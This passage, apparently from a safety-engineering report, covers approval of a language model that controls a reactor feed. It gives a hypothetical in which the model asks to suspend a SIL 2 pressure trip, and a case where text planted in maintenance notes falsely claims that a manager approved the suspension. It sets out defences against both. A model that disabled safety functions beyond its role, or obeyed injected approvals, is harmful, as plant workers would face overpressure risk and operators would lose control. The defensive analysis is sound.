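The model's stated confidence adds almost nothing to this decision. If the model sent one feed command a minute, it would send 525,600 a year. It is allowed to cause at most 0.047 overpressures a year, or about one for every 11 million commands. No confidence figure from a language model comes close to supporting that rate, so most of the risk reduction has to come from the limits on the feed.

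### Suspend the trip for ten minutes

Suppose the model predicts that the pressure will briefly exceed the trip point without causing harm. It sends a request to suspend the trip for ten minutes, with a stated confidence of 99.9999%. This would disable the SIL 2 function itself, which the model's role does not permit. The program rejects the request, alerts an operator and leaves the trip active.

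A higher confidence would not change the answer, even if it were accurate. At 0.1 overpressures a year, a random ten-minute period has about two chances in a million of containing one. A program that always predicted "no overpressure" would be right 99.9998% of the time, but it would miss every one of the rare events that the shutdown exists for.

The model would also request its ten minutes when the pressure was already close to the trip point, which is when a real overpressure is most likely. If a blocked line made the pressure reading too low, both the prediction and the confidence would depend on that false reading.

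Brom gives a rule for when a calibrated model should act without asking a person. Its confidence must exceed 1 minus the loss from asking divided by the loss from a wrong action. If a burst vessel is a million times as bad as asking an operator, the threshold is 0.999999. To show with 95% confidence that the model is right that often, engineers would need about 3 million correct outputs in a row, all from situations in which the model proposed suspending the trip. Even then, the evidence would only support giving the model a new role, which would make it part of the SIL 2 function, and would not allow a confidence score to override the existing role.

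### What reopens approval

An approval covers a particular combination of model, equipment, task and authority. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies this to robots, where tests with one gripper or workspace do not justify using a different one. It also requires the system to keep monitoring the conditions the approval depends on while the robot works. The table shows what different changes would mean for the reactor.

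| Change | Evidence that engineers must renew | Evidence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Tests and proofs of the model, calibration, estimate of the demands it causes | Inspection of connections and permissions |
| New recipe, catalyst or transmitter | Tests that assumed the old conditions, and the trip point if pressure can rise faster | Proofs of how the network responds to stated readings |
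| Drift in the inputs or results | Performance estimates and confidence thresholds | Proofs, and the inspection of connections |
| Tampering with inputs | Every result that may include false data, and the security of the affected connection | Tests of protection that does not use those inputs |

Retraining and new equipment are easy to notice if the plant controls its changes properly. A hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, shows whether the installed version is the approved one. The approval should end when the hash changes.

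Drift is harder to notice because each day looks like the one before. Plant staff can compare recent readings with those in the approved evidence and count how often the command limits intervene. If the model causes even one overpressure in its first year, engineers should reopen the approval, because the chance of that is less than 5% at the allowed rate of 0.047 a year.

Brom also tested ways to respond to drift. When a change made the model worse, setting a new confidence threshold for each period met the promised accuracy most often. An automatic retraining loop did not meet the success criterion Brom had set in advance. But setting a new threshold requires recent cases with known answers. A digital assistant collects thousands of requests that could supply them, while the reactor's engineers would have to update the simulator and test again.

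Tampering can defeat the monitors as well as the model, because an attacker can choose false readings that look normal. If a language model reads maintenance notes, someone could also add a sentence saying that the safety manager has approved a suspension of the trip. That sentence could raise the model's confidence and appear to give it permission. The checking program should therefore take permissions only from a protected list that the model cannot edit, not from the text of a request. If engineers suspect tampering, they should remove the model's authority and let the conventional controller run the feed while they investigate.
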